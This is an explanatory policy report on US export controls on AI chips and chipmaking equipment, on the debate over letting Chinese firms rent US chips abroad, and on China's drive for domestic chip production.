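# Restricting Chinese chipmaking while letting Chinese firms rent US chips

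## Three ways to supply computing power, and what the US restricts

Training and running AI models takes large amounts of computing power, or compute, most of which comes from specialised processors that only a handful of companies can design or make. The leading designer, Nvidia, is American, as are several major suppliers of chipmaking equipment. Since 2018, and much more broadly since 2022, the United States has used export controls to limit how much compute reaches China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls, which require companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad.

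The controls can restrict chip factories in China and Chinese firms' use of chips designed by American companies. Americans who follow the subject disagree about which to restrict. Some would concentrate on the factories and let Chinese firms rent American chips in data centres outside China, so that the US keeps the revenue and some control. Others would also block Chinese firms from using American chips, and still others would sell China the chips outright.

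### What an AI chip does and what it takes to make one

Most of the arithmetic in an AI model is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying grids of numbers together and adding up the results. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images on a screen, became the standard AI chips because they do thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. Nvidia has since specialised its GPUs further, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) show in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* In 2017 the company added units called Tensor Cores. Each of the first ones could multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third in one tick of the chip's clock, a total of 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Later versions handle larger grids and can also use shorter numbers, which are less exact but quicker to process.

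Fast processors need fast memory. Without it, they would spend most of their time idle, waiting for the next batch of data, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* by the Washington think tank CSIS. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips that sits right beside the processor. CSIS cites an estimate by Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

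Engineers design a chip by laying out billions of transistors with specialised software, much of it American, then send the design to a chip factory, called a fab. A fab that makes chips to other companies' designs is called a foundry. Nvidia owns no fab and relies on the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. In China, the only foundry that can make advanced AI chips in significant numbers is SMIC, whose customers include Huawei, which designs the Ascend series.

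What a fab can make depends mostly on its equipment. Machines print the circuit with light, etch it, deposit thin layers of material and inspect the result, again and again. The finest printing needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which it has never sold to China. Many fabs in China do have the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These can reach finer detail than their makers intended through multipatterning, in which the fab prints a single layer in several passes. CSIS calls the technique critical to SMIC's production of "7 nm" chips, AI chips for Huawei among them. (The label names a generation of manufacturing; smaller numbers are later generations.)

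HBM comes from only three large producers, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Making it requires special machines, such as those that form the vertical connections through the stack. The last step, packaging, joins processor and memory so closely that they work as one part. Packaging has become more important as processors have approached the largest area that a printing machine can expose at once. Since 2024, Nvidia has got around that limit by joining two pieces of silicon in one package.

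A shortage at any of these stages limits the number of finished chips, so a government can try to slow a rival's production by restricting any of them. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US also claims authority over goods that foreign firms make abroad with American technology. In 2020 the first Trump administration stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips on the grounds that TSMC's factories depend on American equipment. The US has since applied the same reasoning to Korean memory chips.

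### The machine, the chip and the hour

A country that leads in chip technology can supply another with computing power by selling it chipmaking machines, selling it chips, or renting it chips by the hour. These options differ in how long the buyer benefits and who has control after the deal.

A chipmaking machine can run for decades, and the fab decides what to make with it. After the sale, the seller's only remaining leverage is servicing, since complicated machines need spare parts and visiting engineers, and a government can forbid its firms to provide them. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) names Japan and the Netherlands as allies whose cooperation Washington would need to limit servicing of machines already in China. Controlling sales is also difficult, because many of the machines that make advanced chips also make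 ordinary ones for cars and appliances. The US rules therefore keep equipment that only an advanced fab needs out of the whole of China, and withhold a much longer list of general equipment from particular customers or for particular purposes.

A chip lasts several years. Its owner chooses what to run on it, can resell it, and keeps it even if the seller's government later restricts sales. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer that probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that had entered China before the US tightened its controls in 2023.

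Renting gives a customer the use of chips for a limited time, while the chips stay in the operator's building. The customer sends programs and data over a network and gets results back, which export lawyers call remote access. The operator can find out who the customer is, measure how much computing power it uses, decline to renew the contract or cut off the service. But the customer keeps what it produces. A company that trains a model on rented chips can copy the finished model home and run it there for years.

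The operator does not have to be American either. In *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, Tang (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies Chinese firms with computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres and is suspected of diverting such chips to China. Renting keeps the chips under American control only if the data centre's operator is American or the US government has some hold over it.

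US law has treated owning advanced chips and renting them differently. Since 17 November 2023, an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are delivered to another country. BIS restated this requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy restricted chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company.

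A government can allow or restrict chipmaking machines and chip rental separately, which gives four combinations. It can also allow outright chip sales under either policy on machines.

| | Rental allowed | Rental forbidden | Outright chip sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight equipment controls | Chinese firms use US chips abroad and can make few of their own | Chinese firms have the few chips they can make, plus old stock and smuggled chips | Chinese firms own US chips but would struggle to replace them with Chinese ones |
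| Loose equipment controls | Chinese firms rent US chips while Chinese fabs expand | Chinese firms turn to Chinese fabs, which can buy the machines to expand | Chinese firms own US chips while Chinese fabs expand |

The proposal to restrict Chinese chipmaking while renting out US chips belongs in the top left cell. Loose equipment controls with a ban on rental are the hardest combination to defend from an American point of view, because they send customers to Chinese fabs and let those fabs buy the equipment to supply them. Actual policy doesn't fit exactly into one cell, because controls can be more or less tight, and the US has never tried to stop all sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The US also currently allows sales of one chip while restricting rental of another.

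### How the rules measure a chip

To restrict powerful chips, a rule has to say what counts as powerful. BIS uses total processing performance (TPP), for which Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

MAC_TOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply–accumulate steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The b is the bit length of the numbers involved.

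Nvidia's H200, which went on sale in 2024, performs about 495 trillion multiply–accumulate steps per second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800. With 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, so its TPP is the same (2 × 990 × 8). Multiplying by b keeps a chip from getting a higher TPP just by using shorter numbers. If the result differs between number lengths, the highest one counts.

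The first control on AI chips, in October 2022, applied only to chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with slower connections and almost unchanged processors, and BIS banned those in 2023. The later criteria no longer include connection speed. They cover any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as weaker chips with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon.

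TPP does not measure memory, which is a real weakness in a metric for AI chips. The H200 has the same TPP as its predecessor, the H100, but has far more HBM and reads it faster. BIS has a separate control on HBM, but it covers HBM as a component and excludes memory already built into a finished AI chip.

TPP can also be added up across all the chips in a building. The rental rule that took effect in November 2026 starts at 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is the combined TPP of about 760 H200s.

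### The main steps since 2018

- 2018: The first Trump administration withholds a limited set of the newest chipmaking equipment and restricts particular Chinese companies.
- September and October 2022: The Biden administration gives up the aim of a lead of one or two generations, and BIS restricts exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for advanced fabs.
- October and November 2023: BIS extends the chip controls to the slowed-down versions and to Chinese-owned companies outside China.
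- December 2024: BIS adds advanced HBM and more types of equipment.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with limits on chip exports to most of the world.
- May 2025: The second Trump administration abandons that rule two days before companies have to comply.
- 2025 and 2026: The same administration approves sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and then of the stronger H200, for which BIS replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
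- 19 November 2026: A licence requirement for large offshore rentals to Chinese firms takes effect.

In 2022 US policy changed in aim as well as scope. Until then, American officials had generally been content to stay a generation or two ahead. Such a policy lets exports advance with the technology, because each new generation at home frees an older one for sale abroad. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, the United States would now "maintain as large of a lead as possible" (quoted in Phillips-Robins and Tan). He expected three families of technology to be particularly important over the coming decade: computing (including microelectronics and AI), biotechnology and clean energy, according to *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022).

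In practice this meant a fixed limit on how powerful a chip China could buy. Nvidia's best chips improve every year, so the gap between them and the chips China could buy would have widened even if BIS had done nothing more, but BIS later lowered the limit as well. The new aim also led the US to target China's fabs because, according to CSIS, refusing to sell China chips achieves little if China can buy the equipment to make them itself. CSIS says the controls were also meant to protect American companies' income by letting them keep selling less advanced products to China.

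The second Trump administration has partly returned to the policy of keeping a relative lead over China. It reportedly plans to let China buy chips about 18 months behind the best available, while most of the controls on chipmaking equipment remain.

The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three groups, as the Carnegie Endowment explains. A small group of close allies faced almost no limits. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo remained barred from importing advanced chips. In the large middle group, each company could import the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and each country was capped at 50,000 for 2025 to 2027, or double that if its government signed an agreement with Washington. Large cloud companies could gain a trusted status that exempted them from the country caps, but they could place no more than 7 percent of their AI computing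 power in any one country in the middle group. The rule also restricted exports of the most advanced models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The rule was meant to keep the largest computing clusters in the United States and allied countries, allow most ordinary trade, and give Washington something to bargain with.

A cap on the number of chips in Malaysia, for example, would have indirectly limited what Chinese firms could rent there, though the rule did not ban renting to them. That limit disappeared when BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm O'Melveny lists the agency's reasons in *Trump Administration Modifies Direction of Regulating AI Chips* (2025): companies had complained that the restrictions held back innovation and access to foreign markets, and the rule was hindering diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe.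 The 2022 and 2023 controls on China itself stayed in force. BIS promised a replacement for the rule but did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

### Why rental stayed legal

The United States never adopted a doctrine of restricting Chinese fabs while renting out chips. The law left rental open until 19 November 2026 because of how BIS interpreted the export rules. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that the rules did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, and it confirmed that view in 2014. BIS reasoned that an export was a transfer of goods, software or technology, and that a customer who logged in to somebody else's computer received none of these. The law firm Wiley Rein recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The controls of 2022 and 2023 left BIS's interpretation in place, so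 a company in Shanghai could rent an H100 in Singapore even though an exporter needed a licence to ship one to Shanghai.

There is some dispute about how far the earlier rules let Chinese firms rent US chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster says that BIS made "significant but contestable" assertions with the new rule about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese firms.

US policymakers mostly described rental as a loophole. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced a bill in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access, and the House of Representatives passed it. When BIS acted, its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule's purpose as preventing circumvention of existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The release gives no indication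 that the US had earlier made a deliberate decision to allow rental.

Such a decision may still come. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), which the research firm Rhodium Group published two weeks after the rule took effect, describes two scenarios for American policy. In one, President Trump steers Chinese demand for rented chips to the large US cloud companies. That would be closer to the proposal than the old law was, since the old law let Chinese firms rent from operators of any nationality and gave Washington no say in the terms.

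## The argument for restricting chipmaking and renting out chips

The policy is based on the views that American companies should rent computing power to China rather than sell it chips, and that if Washington gives up any of its controls, those on chipmaking equipment should go last. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND made both points in August 2025 on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a podcast episode about Nvidia's H20 chip. He saw no long-run benefit in selling China chips, but said that if the US wanted Chinese firms to have computing power, it should act like a landlord, who rents out a building and still owns it.

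### How the argument developed

Rental first came up as a gap in the export controls. In May 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, which pointed out that the controls did not stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips through cloud providers, which rent out computing power. Georgetown University's CSET, which published the same analysis, recommended leaving this access alone for the time being because controlling it did not look feasible and might do harm.

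That October, the CNAS essay *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (Foreign Policy, 2023) presented the cloud as a solution to flaws in the 2022 controls, which it argued were too broad and too easy to get around. They applied to every buyer in China, however harmless, yet a barred company could smuggle chips, rent them legally, or steal a finished model. The essay also warned that broad bans could make American firms lose the market dominance that gives Washington control over AI hardware. It made this complaint about equipment controls as well as chip controls, so the argument for the cloud did not begin as an argument for restricting Chinese chipmaking.

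Access to chips can be controlled more precisely through the cloud than through export bans. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that cloud providers verify who their clients are, as banks do. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud* explained that the Commerce Department had banned exports of the best chips to all of China because it could not tell who was using them there, whereas a cloud provider can tell its customers apart and cut off one of them.

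By August 2025, the alternative to renting chips to Chinese firms was selling them. The Trump administration had banned H20 sales to China in April and reversed the ban in July, and the president then announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) appeared within days of that announcement. After the administration approved the stronger H200 in December, AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) took up the idea of renting instead of selling, crediting it to Heim and Janet Egan.

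### Why machines come first

Chipmaking machines are the highest priority for export controls because they benefit the buyer for longest. Heim said he would object far more strongly to selling EUV machines than to selling AI chips. He thought it made sense that chip controls were the first to be lifted.

Chris Miller, who has written a history of the chip industry, said on the same podcast that withholding chipmaking machines reduces toolmakers' sales but spares TSMC and other chipmakers some Chinese competition. Selling GPUs, he said, brings Nvidia revenue but gives American AI developers stronger competitors. A government that restricts the machines but allows GPU sales is therefore protecting its chipmakers while strengthening its AI companies' competitors.

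*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also proposes controlling chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips, though for a very different purpose. It drafts a treaty under which the US and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Sales of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking equipment would not. The treaty's executive council, which includes both the US and China, would have to agree to each equipment transfer after judging the risk that the buyer might divert the machines or leave the treaty. The treaty is stricter about equipment because, again, manufacturing capacity outlasts chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues particularly fear that a country could join, build up a supply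 chain, and then withdraw.

Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither chips nor chipmaking machines, but they could still rent chips located in member countries. The coalition could forbid this if necessary. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals of this kind. Two include export controls on fab equipment, and only the draft by Scher and colleagues addresses cloud access for non-members.

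The parallel with the treaty supports the ranking better than it supports renting, because the treaty includes two controls that an ordinary rental contract lacks. Inspectors would monitor what the chips were used for, and nobody could carry out a training run of more than 10^24 operations, regardless of who owned the hardware.

### Control over rented chips

RAND writes that sold chips are "gone forever". It argues that a provider renting out chips can check customers for links to the Chinese military, and that customers will find it much harder to pass the computing power on to others. Each rental renewal is also a chance to negotiate, whereas chip buyers come back only every three or four years. RAND expects renting to bring in more income than selling because both the chip designer and the cloud company get paid.

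AI Frontiers adds that a provider could detect and stop prohibited work, such as very large training runs. The provider could also let customers use an American model without giving them the weights, which would keep them from retraining the model to remove its safeguards. But AI Frontiers also lists being able to stop China from renting at all as an advantage of the cloud. It proposes renting chips to the world instead of exporting them, which would not require renting to China.

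Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compares a chip to a generator. The manufacturer can't control what the owner powers with it, and the owner can replace it with another brand. A cloud provider is more like an electricity company, which keeps control of supply and price. The article notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both started on Nvidia chips and moved most of their work to other hardware without any government telling them to. If they could switch, Chinese developers under political pressure to switch probably can too.

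This is good evidence against the idea that selling chips creates dependence, but it also applies to renting, since a developer who can switch away from purchased Nvidia chips can also switch away from rented ones. Renting gives the provider the power to cut off supply, but that power is useful only while the developer has no alternative.

### Would rental hold back Huawei?

Supporters of selling US chips to China say the sales reduce the pressure on China to develop its own chips, and RAND expects similar benefits from renting them out. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips needs Huawei's chips less. Huawei then earns less, and fewer programmers use its software and help improve it.

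Heim is the best-known advocate of renting, but he accepts only part of this argument. He agrees that Huawei's software will be worse if fewer people use it. But SMIC's most advanced production goes first into smartphones, so its technology will improve whether or not AI developers buy Huawei's chips. He also thinks Beijing will develop its chip industry in any case. He compares Nvidia to Volkswagen, which made a lot of money in China without stopping the rise of the Chinese carmaker BYD.

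Experience with sales so far supports his doubts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that the decision to sell H200s did not appear to be altering China's push to make its own AI hardware and software. Beijing can also create demand for Chinese chips by decree, and has told data centres in China to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. Rental might do slightly better than sales at reducing that demand, since an order to data centres in China does not cover chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia.

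### Why not restrict both?

Most of these arguments compare renting with selling, and give much less reason to prefer renting to supplying nothing. The US could restrict Chinese fabs and forbid rental at the same time, so the two aims compete only if forbidding rental has drawbacks. A ban could speed up Chinese fabs or reduce US revenue, leverage or goodwill among allies.

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) lists faster Chinese chip development among the arguments against cloud controls. Companies that cannot rent Nvidia chips will order more from Huawei, and Beijing will have more reason to subsidise the industry. But extra orders increase production only if the fabs can expand, and the controls on equipment and memory are meant to prevent that. A fab that cannot get more machines will raise its prices and take longer to fill orders. So the better the equipment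 controls work, the less there is to gain from allowing rental, at least in the short run. In the longer run, the extra money could pay for developing Chinese chipmaking machines.

Providers that turn away Chinese customers lose revenue only to the extent that nobody else wants the chips. AI Frontiers notes that American AI companies have had trouble getting enough chips, in which case a provider could probably find another customer.

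Allied goodwill is harder to replace. Tan expects foreign governments to object if Washington decides whom data centres in their countries may serve. Operators might also switch to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork, although China currently has few to export. Beijing could also retaliate. After the US extended export controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, and both governments then suspended their measures for a year. China still accounts for 93 percent of the world's magnet manufacturing, on which the American defence industry depends.

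Tan argues that renting out chips could both increase and reduce US leverage. The US can take away a service later only if Chinese firms are using it now. But as long as they can rent the best chips, Beijing has less need to buy any, which weakens Washington's bargaining position on export licences. Rental may also help American intelligence agencies learn about Chinese AI development, because the law lets them collect information on foreigners from US cloud companies. Tan thinks Chinese firms probably prefer data centres in third countries for this reason, so the intelligence benefit would be larger if they moved to American clouds.

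### An invented example

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on whether forbidding rental speeds up Chinese fabs. All the numbers here are made up. Let a unit be a fixed amount of computing power for one year, and suppose that Chinese-made chips provide 100 units in year 0. If the US allows rental, Chinese firms rent another 200 units every year and the domestic supply grows by 20 percent a year. If it forbids rental, they get only the domestic supply, but that grows by 25 percent. The total in year *t* is then:

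Rental allowed: 100 × 1.20^t + 200

Rental forbidden: 100 × 1.25^t

In year 3, China has 373 units of computing power if the US allows rental and 195 if it does not. The no-rental path overtakes the rental path in year 9, with 745 units against 716. Its cumulative total since year 0 overtakes in year 14.

The outcome is very sensitive to the growth rate without rental. The table keeps everything else the same.

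| Domestic growth if the US forbids rental | Annual supply overtakes the rental path | Cumulative supply overtakes the rental path |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no effect on fabs) | Never | Never |
| 21% | Year 15 | Year 22 |
| 22% | Year 13 | Year 18 |
| 25% | Year 9 | Year 14 |
| 30% | Year 7 | Year 10 |
| 40% | Year 5 | Year 7 |

In the first row, forbidding rental leaves China with 200 fewer units a year. The result also depends on how much Chinese firms would have rented. If they would have rented only 50 units a year and growth is 25 percent, the overtaking happens in year 5, or year 8 for the cumulative total.

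If an American government wants China to have less computing power when it matters most, then in the 25 percent case it should forbid rental if that critical period falls in the first eight years. If the period comes later, the government has a reason to allow rental. The choice therefore depends partly on forecasts of AI progress. Scher and colleagues cite expert estimates from 2025 of when AI could automate AI research. The medians range from 2028 to 2033, which are years 2 to 7 if year 0 is 2026.

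Heim was unsure about timing but thought AI could be a very big deal within three or four years, and he wanted to guard against that possibility. He acknowledged that selling chips now will do little damage if nothing decisive happens in the next five years, because the chips will be obsolete by then. The same reasoning applies to rental. Equipment controls are still worth having if the critical period comes late, because chipmaking machines keep producing new chips. But someone who expects the critical period within a few years has little reason to allow rental, even with very strict equipment controls.

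Renting now and stopping later complicates this. Suppose the US allows rental up to year 5 and then ends it, and China's domestic supply grows by 25 percent a year after that. China's total drops from 449 units in year 5 to 311 in year 6. It would have had 381 units in year 6 if the US had forbidden rental from the start, so the late cut-off leaves it with about 18 percent less, and the gap persists. This is the most favourable case for renting. It works only if Washington recognises the right moment to stop and if whatever Chinese developers achieved with six years of rented chips doesn't matter much.

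### The rival positions

The House Select Committee on China wants to close both routes. Its report *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) found that China was still the largest market for chipmaking equipment and bought many advanced chips legally, and concluded that China bypasses chip controls through the cloud. The committee backs three bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require licences for advanced chips going to countries of concern, and the SCALE Act would base export limits on what China can make itself. The Remote Access Security Act, Lawler's bill on rental, passed the House by 369 votes to 22, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026).

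John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, is also co-sponsoring a bill to help cloud providers flag suspicious customers and report misuse, according to the committee's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026). Customer checks are thus as useful to those who want to block Chinese access to the cloud as to those who want to allow it.

American Compass, a conservative think tank, takes a similar position on sales. Its paper *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* calls for a ban on selling China advanced chips or the machines to make them. American Compass argues that China has repeatedly let foreign companies in long enough to learn from them and then pushed them out, and it cites solar panels, electric vehicles and telecommunications as examples of industries the US lost. On that view, trying to keep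 China dependent on American chips would repeat the same mistake.

Supporters of selling chips include Nvidia and several Trump administration officials. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has spoken of getting China addicted to American AI technology. AI Frontiers quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, as saying "Winning the AI race = market share". His colleague Michael Kratsios points to 5G, where Western suppliers had no package that could compete abroad with Huawei's. Jensen Huang ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026). He used to say that restrictions had cut the company's share of the Chinese market from 95 percent to 50. ChinaTalk host Jordan Schneider objected that the market itself had shrunk, so the lower share did not show that Huawei had filled the gap.

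AI Frontiers disputes the comparison with 5G because Huawei's 5G equipment runs only with Huawei's software, whereas a customer can run a Chinese model on an American chip. The usual arguments for sales, as listed by the Washington Examiner, include the claims that Chinese chips are already as good as American ones and that sales will keep China addicted. The second would be hard to achieve if the first were true. Still, advocates of sales agree with advocates of renting that chipmaking tools should remain restricted. In August 2025 Miller described the administration's policy as selling the GPUs while keeping the controls on those tools.

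The case for relaxing the controls more generally starts with the incentive that scarcity gives China to develop substitutes. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that denying China American-designed chips will push it to develop its own more effectively and so weaken American leadership. The same argument could apply to chipmaking machines, because a fab that cannot buy foreign equipment becomes a customer for Chinese equipment. The difference is how long China would need to develop a substitute. Miller mentions the view that replicating EUV machines would take China a decade, and a ban on them would still limit what it can make during that time.

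Others would sell chips but ration them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested selling H200s a few at a time and using each shipment as leverage, and warned that selling millions of them could upend the AI race. Phillips-Robins and Tan would make sales conditional on the United States keeping its lead in total computing power.

### Same chips, same models

The obvious objection to renting is that developers can train the same models on rented chips as on their own. Tan says the cloud is more than enough for training the most advanced models and for intelligence analysis. A military needs its own chips only for some uses, such as autonomous weapons and split-second battlefield decisions.

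Advocates of renting reply that a provider can refuse military customers and stop dangerous training runs. Providers have the technical means to do so, but according to Tan they generally say that they don't monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy. A customer can also use a shell company to hide its identity, or split a training run among several data centres. And a provider that enforced a limit on training would be withholding what leading Chinese developers most want to rent. Those developers would then have more reason to turn to Huawei, so stricter supervision makes renting less likely to draw demand away from Huawei.

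A better reply is that a developer who takes a model home still needs chips every time someone uses it. Heim points out that recent models use far more computing power per answer because they work through problems at length. Ending rental would reduce how many people or AI agents could use the model at once, though the developer would still have it. How much protection that gives depends on how many of its own chips China has by then.

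### A cut-off that works once

The other main objection, as Tan puts it, is that the administration "can pull this lever only once". If the US ends rental too early, it gives up its future leverage for a small gain. Once Chinese firms lose access, they will replace what they can, and a second threat will matter much less to them. Tan offers this as a reason to leave rental alone for now. It also weakens the case for renting, because the promised control depends largely on Washington timing one decision well.

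The longer the US waits to cut off China's access to rented chips, the less damage the cut-off can do. In the invented example, rented chips provide two-thirds of China's computing power in year 0, 45 percent in year 5 and 24 percent in year 10.

One answer is that Washington can bargain with the threat of cutting off cloud access without carrying it out. Tan says that the legal authority to restrict access might be enough to win concessions. The US could also act against one customer at a time or toughen the terms at each renewal, as RAND envisages. But customers respond to threats as well as to bans. Heim said that China's big cloud companies were buying Huawei's chips as a hedge even while they could get Nvidia's, because American policy had changed so often and they did not know when they would lose access.

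The US has now used some of its power to restrict chip rentals. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, described the November 2026 rule as closing a loophole, but BIS can grant a licence to one customer and refuse it to another. Chinese firms that still want to rent now have to decide how much to rely on a supply that needs Washington's approval.

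## What Chinese plans and officials say about making chips at home

China's leaders wanted a domestic chip industry long before the United States restricted chip exports. Their industrial plans have covered semiconductors since the 1950s, according to *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (2019), published by the US International Trade Commission. They used to give economic growth as their main reason. From about 2013 they also treated chips as a matter of national security, and they now see them as necessary for China to lead in AI.

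### From economic growth to national security

In 2011 the State Council, China's cabinet, described chips and software as an important foundation for the economy and put little weight on security. DigiChina's *Chips for China I* (2022), an article from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, dates the shift towards security to the next few years. In September 2013 a vice premier, Ma Kai, linked chips to "national information security". In April 2014 China's leader, Xi Jinping, announced a broader definition of national security that included science and technology. Two months later the State Council issued guidelines for the chip industry, which it said "supports economic and social development and safeguards national security". *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, commented that Chinese chipmakers were still too weak to support the country's defence and that this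 might be their last opportunity.

The guidelines set up a leading group of senior officials and a national investment fund, according to Xinhua's *China announces measures to boost IC industry* (2014). Digitimes reported that the fund's planned size was 120 billion yuan, then worth $19.3 billion. The finance ministry and state-owned banks and companies put up the money, and provincial funds offered tens of billions of dollars more, according to *China Aggressively Targets Support for its Domestic Semiconductor Industry*, by the law firm King & Spalding. The government wanted China to make half the chips it used by 2020. The national fund raised a second round of 204 billion yuan in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024.

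In *Made in China 2025* (2015), its ten-year manufacturing strategy, the State Council complained that China was "highly dependent on foreign countries" for core technologies and high-end equipment. That September, the State Strategic Advisory Committee, under a vice premier, published a more detailed plan, the *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2015). The committee expected Chinese chip output to equal 49 percent of domestic demand by 2020 and 75 percent by 2030. It also recommended second and third rounds of the chip fund, years before either existed.

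The committee's list of technologies to develop looks a lot like what the US and its allies later restricted. It included EUV machines, multipatterning, and the equipment that makes the vertical connections in stacked chips such as HBM. Chinese suppliers were to provide half the equipment for production lines at 90 to 32 nanometres, and then half for lines at 20 to 14 nanometres. The US had not yet restricted any of this for China as a whole, apart from older limits on military technology.

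### Chips in the AI plans

In 2017 the State Council issued a plan to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. The House Select Committee on China sees that plan and Made in China 2025 as the start of Beijing's effort to control every layer of AI, from chipmaking equipment to chips, software and applications.

On 25 April 2025, the Politburo, the Party's leadership body, held its second study session on AI, after one in October 2018. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), translated by CSET, Xi called for "mastering core technologies such as high-end microchips and foundational software". He wanted China to build an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software, which in Chinese policy language means one that foreigners cannot shut down or hold back.

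In the same speech, Xi listed plentiful data, a huge industrial base, many uses for the technology and a large market as China's strengths in AI. He said China still had to master chips and basic software. Domestic chipmaking is so central to the country's AI plans partly because Chinese leaders believe they already have most of the other ingredients, and chips are the one that a foreign government has shown it can withhold.

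China's two most recent five-year plans differ mostly in urgency. The Party's November 2020 proposal for the 14th plan, which covered 2021 to 2025, contained no numerical targets, according to CSET's note on the CCP Central Committee's *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2020). In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Paul Triolo of the Asia Society says the 14th plan treated chips and AI as part of ordinary modernisation, while the 15th focuses much more on security and removing bottlenecks. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan and six in the old one.

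China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026. In it, the government promises "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, basic software and a few other fields (EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*). It plans to improve advanced manufacturing processes, speed up work on equipment and materials, and develop dense memory, AI chips and the software to run them. The Party first used the phrase "unconventional measures", which others translate as "extraordinary measures", in October 2025. The consultancy Trivium China wrote then that its meaning was still unclear (*Beijing vows “extraordinary measures” for tech self-sufficiency*, 2025).

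### Why Beijing wants its own chips

Xi gave the fullest official explanation of the fear of being cut off in a speech to the Party's economic commission on 10 April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. In the speech, *Major Issues Concerning China's Strategies* (Xi 2021), he called for "import substitution across the board" and wanted "at least one substitute for each major product and supply channel". He said domestic supply chains had to be "self-sufficient at critical moments" in areas vital to national security. He did not mention chips, but the next month the United States moved to stop TSMC from making them for Huawei, which was the kind of event he had in mind.

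Xi also wanted the rest of the world to rely more on China, to deter attempts to cut its supply chains. China's 2025 restrictions on rare earths showed how that can work, and the 15th plan includes strengthening the country's advantage in them.

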